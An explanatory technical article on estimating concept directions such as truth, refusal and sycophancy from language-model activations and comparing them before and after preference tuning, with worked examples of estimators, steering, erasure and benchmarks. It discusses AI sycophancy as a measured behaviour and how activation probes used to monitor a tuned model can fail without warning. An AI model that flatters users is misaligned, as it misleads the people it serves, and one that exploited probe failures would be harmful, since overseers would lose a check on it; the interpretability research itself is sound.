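# Estimating concept directions in language models before and after preference tuning

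## Activations, concept directions and the stages of training

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that tracks a concept such as truth, refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers estimate these vectors from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then compare an earlier and a later version of the same model to learn what the training in between changed inside it. Much of this work concerns preference tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on judgments about which of two responses is better. The effects of preference tuning on a model's internal computation are harder to establish than its effects on what the model writes, because quite different internal changes can produce the same output.

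### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention component moves information between token positions and a feed-forward component processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

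An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, write $h_i^l(s)$ for the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ when the model processes a statement $s$. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, each activation has several thousand entries. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 of these vectors, so researchers have to choose which layers and positions to study.

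A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation $h$. If $\hat{d}$ is a direction scaled to length one, the projection $h^\top \hat{d}$ is a single number that measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat{d}$. For a sycophancy direction, projections should ideally be large when the model is producing flattery and small when it is being candid.

### The linear representation hypothesis

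The hope is based on an observation about word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one vector can represent the step from female to male. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

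*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. The strong form holds that every feature a network uses is a direction. This is probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are directions. Counterexamples can't refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them.

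Work on concept directions needs something in between, and needs it for one concept at a time. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a usable version: a property corresponds, at least approximately, to a single direction such that the projection rises with the presence of the property. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes down a more demanding picture, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

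$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

If something like this sum holds, it explains why contrasting examples are useful. Subtracting the average activation on candid replies from the average on flattering replies to similar prompts should largely cancel the vectors for everything the two sets share.

Even the modest version can hold in one setting and fail in another. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model that Nanda and colleagues trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) recovered the board with only 62–75% accuracy when the researchers labelled the discs "black" and "white", but accuracy reached 99% when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". The network represented the board linearly, but using a slightly different concept from the one the researchers had first looked for.

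Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once it specifies the model, the location inside the model, the feature and the dataset. Comparisons across training should therefore change only the model and keep the layer, the definition of the concept and the examples fixed, since a difference between two directions could otherwise come from any of them. It also follows that if a direction represents a concept in a base model (a model after pretraining and before any later training), we can only conjecture that it does so in the tuned version.

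The evidence for linear representations is reasonably encouraging for the concepts that matter most here. Agarwal and colleagues, cited in the survey, found linear representations of refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, among other concepts, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. In a 28-layer model, their probes and interventions worked best at the 15th layer. Other experiments also usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, but nobody has explained why. The mathematical arguments for why linear structure should arise apply only to the final layer.

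### Reading a direction, steering with it, and whether the model uses it

"The model has a sycophancy direction" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Sycophancy is readable if a probe, or simply the projection, separates activations on flattering replies from activations on candid ones. This shows that the information is present, but not that anything later in the network depends on it. Flattering replies contain more praise and more exclamation marks, and a probe could succeed by detecting those. For this reason, Lee and colleagues separate the *formation* of a representation from its *use*, and cite Geiger and colleagues (2021) for the point that probing alone cannot establish that a model relies on what a probe finds.

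A second meaning is that adding the direction to the model's activations changes its output. Steering tests this by replacing an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If flattery increases with $\alpha$, the later layers respond to this vector. Braun (2025) cautions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular prompts, and that strong steering degrades the text. In his own experiments, on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality, steering Llama 2 7B Chat was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour separated well along the direction. He also derived vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions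 but performed about equally well, so a successful steering experiment does not single out one vector as *the* representation of a behaviour.

The strongest meaning is that the model itself uses the direction when nobody interferes. Steering is suggestive here but not decisive, since a large added vector can push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches. Ablation comes closer. It removes the component of the activation along the direction,

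$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - (h^\top \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

and leaves the rest alone. If the model then stops flattering and otherwise writes as before, its flattery depended on that component. A null result says less, because the model may carry the same information along other directions too.

### From pretraining to a finished chat model

*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides language model training into pretraining, which gives the model general knowledge and ability, and post-training, which adapts it to particular tasks and requirements. Most companies release only the end points of this process. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate models, so its releases are a convenient guide to the usual sequence of stages.

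In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. They then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, a stage called "midtraining", and finished with a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-like text, so a direction in it may reflect more than raw web text.

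The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers assemble prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, used about 939,000 prompts at this stage. SFT raises the probability of good responses but doesn't directly penalise bad ones. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses from a preference dataset, the probability of the rejected responses rose too.

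Unlike SFT, preference tuning uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Its original form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the SFT model generates two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. They need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

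Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, pursues the same objective by minimising a single loss over a fixed set of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

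Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of such triples and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over that dataset. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the SFT model, so $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The constant $\beta$ corresponds to the strength of the drift penalty in RLHF, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

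At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and each pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to the loss. If training doubles the probability of a candid preferred response and halves that of a flattering rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.139 and the pair's loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $\Delta$, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

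The loss depends only on output probabilities. Any weight change that widens the gap lowers the loss, whether it rebuilds the model's representation of flattery or only weakens that representation's effect on the output. The training objective therefore doesn't determine how the model changes internally.

Unlike DPO, ORPO (Hong et al.) trains on the SFT loss plus a penalty on the rejected response, so it needs neither a reference model nor a prior SFT stage. A study of ORPO therefore has no SFT checkpoint (the weights saved at a given point in training) from the same run to compare the tuned model with.

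The last stage in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems such as mathematics questions with known answers, and a program checks its responses. The model receives a reward only when a response passes the check, so the reward does not depend on human preferences.

### Which checkpoints to compare

The simplest comparison, and often the only one available, sets a base model against the finished chat model. It measures the combined effect of SFT, preference tuning and whatever reinforcement learning followed. Each of these can change behaviour a good deal. Lambert and colleagues scored their 8-billion-parameter model after every stage (higher is better throughout):

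| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate against a GPT-4 model, %) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain after SFT occurs during DPO, and the safety average drops at the same stage. Comparing a direction in only the base and final models doesn't show which stage changed it, and opposite changes at two stages could cancel out.

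Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint comes much closer to isolating preference tuning, because the DPO model is the SFT model after one more stage of training. But that stage also introduces new text. The preference data for Tülu 3 includes about 65,000 instruction-following prompts that the SFT data lacks, and some of its responses come from other language models. A direction might therefore shift mostly because of the new text rather than the preference labels. Separating the two effects requires training control models on the same text without the labels.

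One also has to check that the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one. Du and colleagues studied a base, an SFT and an Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the SFT version is the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 model, and Meta built the Instruct version separately from the same base. The difference between the two therefore reflects both preference tuning and all the other differences between Meta's data and the Allen Institute's. Names can be misleading within a single release too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT started from the weights of Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a model tuned to write out long reasoning. The step from the base model to Instruct-SFT therefore includes two rounds of fine-tuning, though the next step, to Instruct-DPO, is unaffected.

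### One change in behaviour, several possible causes

An SFT model might praise a user's bad business plan and, after DPO, point out its flaws. Its representation of flattery may have changed, so that the old direction no longer tracks the concept and a new estimate gives a different one. Or the old direction may still track flattery, but the same plan now produces a smaller projection along it. It could also be that the direction and the projection are both unchanged but the later layers respond to them less, in which case adding the old vector at the old strength would produce less flattery than before.

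These can also occur together. A behavioural evaluation would show the same improvement in every case, because it scores only the reply. The differences would matter to someone monitoring the tuned model with a probe built on the SFT model. The probe might keep working in the last case, since the direction still tracks flattery there, but it could fail without warning in the first.

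## Estimating a direction from contrasting examples

To compare a sycophancy direction before and after preference tuning, researchers have to estimate it separately from each model's activations. The usual procedure is short and requires no training, but it leaves several choices open, and two reasonable sets of choices can give quite different vectors for the same model. Some estimators are also sensitive to changes in the model that do not affect others, so the choice of estimator partly determines which changes the comparison detects.

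### From pairs of texts to a vector

The researcher starts by collecting texts that show the concept and matching texts that don't. For sycophancy these could be 200 business plans, each followed once by a flattering reply and once by a candid one. The model then processes all 400 texts, and the researcher stores one activation from each, always from the same layer and the same kind of token position (the last token of the reply, say). Averaging the flattering activations gives $\mu^+$, averaging the candid ones gives $\mu^-$, and subtracting gives the difference of means:

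$$d_{\text{DM}} = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

The second form applies when the texts come in pairs, as they do here. It gives the same vector as the first, along with $n$ individual difference vectors, which are useful for choosing a layer.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector, and the paper shows that other common estimators often don't. Real differences vary in direction and length, and a few very long ones can dominate the average. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, therefore scale each difference to length one before adding them. They show that the direction of this sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate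 if the scaled differences scatter around the concept direction in a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere.

The last step is to validate the direction on texts that were not used to estimate it. The simplest check is to project each held-out activation onto the direction, set a threshold halfway between the two class means, and count how many texts fall on the correct side. If the held-out texts come from the same source as those used for the estimate, a good score shows only that the direction works on that kind of text. New topics and formats are a harder test, but a good score on them still shows only that the concept can be read from the activations.

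### Correcting for correlated features

The difference of means ignores how activations vary within each class. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements, and they used the difference of means in two versions, which they call mass-mean probes. The plain version projects activations onto $d_{\text{DM}}$. The corrected version projects them onto

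$$d_{\text{cov}} = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu^+ - \mu^-\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each one the mean of its own class. This is linear discriminant analysis, a classification method that Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

A two-dimensional example makes the difference between the versions concrete. Suppose that activations on flattering replies have mean $(1, 0)$ and activations on candid replies have mean $(-1, 0)$. Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$. For the corrected direction,

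$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But it predicts much of the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting some of the second coordinate from the first cancels that noise. If the classes are normally distributed, a threshold along the difference of means classifies 84% of replies correctly, and one along the corrected direction classifies 95%.

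Suppose that tuning changes only the correlation, from 0.8 to −0.8. The difference of means is still $(2, 0)$, but the corrected direction becomes $(5.56, 4.44)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the old one. A researcher using the difference of means would report that the sycophancy direction is unchanged, while one using the corrected direction would report that it has nearly vanished, and both would have computed correctly. The 0.22 is not evidence that flattery now moves activations in a new direction, because the class means have not moved. The change still matters for monitoring, because a probe along the old corrected direction falls from 95% to 72% accuracy on the new activations, while the difference of means stays at 84%.

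The same caution applies to logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe. With labels $y_i = +1$ for texts with the concept and $-1$ for the rest, it looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top h_i + b)}\right)$$

and $w$ serves as the concept direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, and the same covariance in both classes, $w$ points along $d_{\text{cov}}$. In the example above, logistic regression would therefore swing round with the correlation too.

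With only a few hundred examples in several thousand dimensions, the estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so researchers have to stabilise it. A plane can also nearly always separate so few points perfectly. Logistic regression then tends towards the plane with the widest margin, unless a penalty on large weights prevents this.

The two kinds of estimate differ more for some concepts than for others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means at every layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. So the choice of estimator matters least when the classes are far apart, and it needs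 more care for concepts that a model represents only weakly.

### The main axis of the paired differences

A third family of estimators uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the paired differences $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, with average $\bar{d}$, it returns

$$v_{\text{PC}} = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(v^\top (d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2$$

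PCA software normally subtracts $\bar{d}$, but here this removes the difference of means and leaves only the variation between pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* points out that in the idealised case where all differences are identical, nothing remains after the subtraction and the first component is undefined.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two variants. One applies PCA directly to the differences. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, then applies PCA to the resulting vectors. Each pair contributes half its difference and the negative of that half. These vectors average to zero, so subtracting the mean does not remove the shift that the pairs share.

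In the two-dimensional example, with the members of each pair drawn independently, the first variant (with the average subtracted) returns $(0.71, 0.71)$ before the correlation flips and $(0.71, -0.71)$ after, and the cosine between these directions is zero. The midpoint variant returns $(0.94, 0.33)$ before and $(0.94, -0.33)$ after, with a cosine of 0.78. The description "the first principal component of the differences" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which variant was used, and that choice can determine the result.

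PCA also can't distinguish $v$ from $-v$. EasySteer fixes the sign by checking which class has the larger average projection and reversing the vector if necessary. Without this step, comparing two models could give a cosine of −0.9 for directions that agree well.

### Reading, steering and erasing

The estimator that best detects a concept often gives a poor direction for changing it. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then tested whether the directions could change a model's verdicts on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. A score of 0 means that this did not change the model's verdicts, and a score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter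 model, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared (0.55 against 0.58), and logistic regression scored higher on the reverse edit, from true to false (0.99 against 0.89). The difference of means therefore often works better for changing verdicts, but not always.

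A blog post from the research group EleutherAI offers an explanation. Suppose that later layers read the concept with some unknown linear function $\beta^\top h + \alpha$. The argument assumes only that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would, even if the labels describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. It follows that $\beta^\top d_{\text{DM}} > 0$. If the inner product were zero or negative, the function's average output would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones, and for the usual convex losses such a function can't predict the labels better than a constant.

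Adding a vector $u$ to the activation changes the function's output by $\beta^\top u$. When $u$ points along the difference of means, this change is positive for every $\beta$ that satisfies the assumption. Any other $u$ has a component at right angles to the difference of means, and for some permitted $\beta$ that component outweighs the rest and lowers the output. In the example, a model that reads flattery with $\beta = (1, 2)$ satisfies the assumption. Adding the difference of means $(2, 0)$ raises the output by 2, but adding the corrected direction $(5.56, -4.44)$ lowers it by about 3.3.

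This is a fairly modest worst-case guarantee. It doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it holds only if the later layers read the concept linearly. Someone who knew $\beta$ would do better to steer along it.

The case for the difference of means is strongest for erasure, which means removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can recover it. Citing the LEACE paper, EleutherAI reports that neutralising the difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient for erasure. In the example, deleting the first coordinate leaves two identical distributions. Deleting the component along the corrected direction leaves the class means different, so a new linear classifier would still reach 68% accuracy. A second EleutherAI post derives the smallest edit that erases a concept when the experimenter knows every label. With equal numbers in both classes, the edit adds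 half the difference of means to each example without the concept and subtracts half from each example with it. EleutherAI warns that this edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover, because the edit depends on the label.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 experiment, compared the estimators on all three tasks, using Llama 2 7B Chat and pairs of short scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate at reading, at about 83%. The vector from the single word "Hate" to the single word "Love" reached 78%, and even random directions reached about 60%, so reading was not a demanding test. In the later layers, logistic regression steered significantly worse than most of the other methods. Removing its direction did not affect the performance of a newly trained classifier. Removing the difference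 of means worked about as well as LEACE. Some information survived on fresh training data, because the guarantee holds exactly only for the data that produced the estimate.

More recent results on steering mostly agree. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B on six concepts and compared how many of 50 outputs showed the desired behaviour with and without steering. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the difference of means raised the share by 28 percentage points, while a linear probe raised it by 6. For sycophancy, the increases were 18 and 10 points, a gap of only four outputs. The probe was slightly better on one concept, and neither method worked on the sentiment of tweets.

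### AxBench

The largest comparison of these methods, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts. Their short descriptions come from a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and another language model had labelled the dictionary entries. The researchers built 144 training examples for each concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, which respond to ordinary instructions while working in the concept. The negative examples are ordinary responses from the model under study, so the two sets differ in author as well as in concept. The researchers estimated directions at two layers in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

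The detection test measures how well projections separate new texts with the concept from texts without it. The texts without it include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model answers general instructions while the researchers add the vector to its activations. A judge model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

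| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear probe did not differ significantly as detectors, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering, which fits the EleutherAI argument. Detection was also easier than the scores make it look, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Asking the model to include the concept scored higher at steering than any of the vectors.

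AxBench didn't test PCA on differences between contrasting pairs, so its low PCA scores don't show that this method works poorly. One of its PCA variants finds the main axis of variation among positive examples alone. The other, which follows a method by Zou and colleagues, uses differences between randomly paired activations, and in many of those pairs both activations belong to the same class.

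Later work changed some of these results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only the SAE features that visibly affect the model's output, which nearly tripled the SAE steering scores. SAE features then outperformed all other activation-based methods at the later layer of Gemma 2 9B. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared methods when the steered text also had to meet a quality threshold. As the threshold rose from 1.2 to 1.5, the gain over the unsteered model fell by 119 percentage points for the paper's own method and by 34 for contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses the difference of means over paired prompts. At stricter thresholds, there was no concept on which every method qualified, so the ranking of steering methods depends a good deal on how much damage to the text one accepts.

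A method can also steer well but detect concepts poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter" on the 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The adapter steered nearly as well as LoRA, a standard lightweight fine-tuning method, but its AUROC as a detector was only 0.571.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained because they come from SAE features, and that its prompts are sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts. This matters here because sycophancy and refusal are dispositions that affect a whole reply, unlike a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applied AxBench's scoring to levels of cognitive complexity in text, CAA scored 0.752 on the level "Understand", compared with 0.950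 for the paper's own method. The 0.239 in the table is an average over one set of concepts and settings, so it is weak evidence of how well the difference of means would steer sycophancy.

### The examples decide what the vector tracks

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. Nguyen and Leng give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in the playing card they name. Isolating one of these differences requires more pairs that share it but vary in the others.

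Even large, clean datasets leave this kind of ambiguity. Marks and Tegmark used statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and a second set with "not" inserted. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false in the two sets were roughly perpendicular. They suggest that a feature such as "close association" is mixed in. Beijing and China are closely associated, so a statement pairing them is true in the plain set but false in the negated one. If $t$ is the shift for truth and $a$ the shift for association, the plain statements give the vector $t + a$ and the negated ones $t - a$. These two vectors are perpendicular when $t$ and $a$ are perpendicular and equally long. Pooling the datasets leaves only $t$, and in the experiments, training on both sets improved accuracy on other kinds of statement.

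To check whether the probes were merely detecting probable text, they also trained some on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. But the same likelihood directions worked surprisingly well as steering vectors on the Spanish words, scoring 0.70 for turning false into true in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in that dataset, so successful steering there is weak evidence that a vector represents truth.

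For behaviours such as sycophancy, many researchers have used two-choice questions. The prompt contains the question and both options, and the two texts in a pair differ only in the letter of the chosen answer, which controls the wording almost perfectly. But the activation at the letter reflects choosing an option, which isn't quite the same as flattering someone at length. The answer that shows the behaviour must also be A as often as B, or the vector will partly encode the letter. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, note that vectors from such questions transfer less well to open-ended writing.

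They follow the "persona vectors" procedure of Chen and colleagues, which starts from a written definition of the trait. A language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions (such as "be flattering" and "be candid") and a set of questions. The model under study then answers 100 questions under each instruction, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer. It writes these replies itself, and they resemble ordinary use. But the two sets differ in their instructions as well as their replies, so the vector may partly encode having been told to flatter. A base model may also produce a weaker contrast simply because it follows instructions less reliably.

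One remedy is to have a judge model score the replies and keep only flattering replies from the first set and candid ones from the second. This removes replies that failed to comply and ties the vector more closely to the behaviour. However, it complicates comparisons across training. If preference tuning has made flattery rare, the tuned model's few flattering replies that pass the filter may come from unusual questions, and the two models' directions would then be estimated from different texts. Giving both models the same fixed texts avoids this, but both models may be unlikely to write such texts themselves.

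### Token position and layer

The activation at one token may represent the concept while the activation at a neighbouring token mostly represents which word is there. To find where Llama 2 models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark gave them a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement about Toronto. The model's verdict changed when they replaced activations at the city name, at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, or at the point where the model gives its answer. They used activations from the punctuation mark in their study. At the last word of the statement, the strongest axes of variation sometimes reflected only the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" clustered together.

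For behaviour in open-ended replies, researchers commonly use either the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, or the average activation over all the tokens of the reply. Robertson and colleagues found that averaging gives better steering vectors, but that the last prompt token is better for choosing where in the network to steer.

The choice of layer can affect steering even when it barely affects detection. In AxBench, the difference of means detected concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B (0.948 and 0.946), but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178. A common remedy, which *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adopts from Rimsky and colleagues, is to try steering at each layer and keep the one with the most balanced effect in both directions. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers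 use a middle layer instead, but that can fail. In a demonstration in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering at the middle layer had no effect on either Gemma 2 2B or a small OLMo 2 model. Steering worked at the layer he chose by applying the model's final output step to intermediate activations and checking whether the concept was already readable there.

Robertson and colleagues use the individual difference vectors instead. They scale each of the $N$ differences at layer $\ell$ to length one, written $\hat{v}_i$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of them:

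$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat{v}_i^\top \hat{v}_j$$

The agreement $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 if all the differences point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. For large $N$, its square root is the average cosine between a single difference and the mean of the scaled differences. An agreement of 0.25 therefore means an average cosine of 0.5, so the difference between a typical pair of texts points about 60 degrees away from the mean.

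They tested this on 20 concepts in each of three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. An automated search tried combinations of layer and steering strength, either over all layers or over only the 15 with the highest agreement. Searching only those 15 reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, and hardly changed the best result. It clearly worsened the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. In most of these 8, agreement at the last prompt token and agreement over the reply peaked in different layers, which a researcher can check before steering. Agreement is therefore useful for shortening the list of layers, but the remaining layers still need a steering test.

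A single average can hide where the disagreement comes from. With five instruction pairs and 100 questions, over 99% of the comparisons in $\mathcal{A}$ are between different questions, so it barely measures whether the five instruction pairs agree on any one question. Robertson and colleagues therefore compute that agreement separately. If the instructions disagree on the same question, better instructions may help. If they agree on each question but the shared direction changes from one question to the next, a single vector will be a compromise however carefully one estimates it. *TopoSteer* (2026) also scores layers from the cloud of differences without any steering trials, and it reports separately whether a high score reflects spread throughout the cloud or a long gap between clusters or outliers.

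Any of these diagnostics can select different layers in a base model and its tuned version, and that difference may itself be worth reporting. A comparison has to use the same layer in both models, so one can choose the layer in one model and use it for the other, or report results for every layer.

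## Measuring whether a direction has changed

Suppose a researcher estimates a sycophancy direction in an SFT model and another in the DPO model trained from it, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Preference tuning may have turned the direction, but two estimates from the *same* model can also differ this much if each uses too few examples or if the two use texts by different authors. Even an accurate cosine measures only one of the ways training can change a direction.

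### Shared coordinates and fitted maps

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions $a$ and $b$ is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The formula multiplies each coordinate of $a$ by the corresponding coordinate of $b$, so it makes sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in both models.

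Two models trained from different random weights will generally have unrelated coordinates in their residual streams. This is because one could rotate every activation in a model's residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs.

A tuned model starts with its base model's weights, and therefore with the same coordinates. Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. Rotating all the coordinates together leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient does not push towards such a rotation. This suggests that the coordinates will drift little, but it doesn't prove that they won't drift at all, because practical optimisers don't follow the gradient exactly. The evidence so far is consistent with little drift. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests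 on four base models and applied them unchanged to models tuned from those bases. The probes remained about as accurate as before, which would be very unlikely if tuning had scrambled the coordinates.

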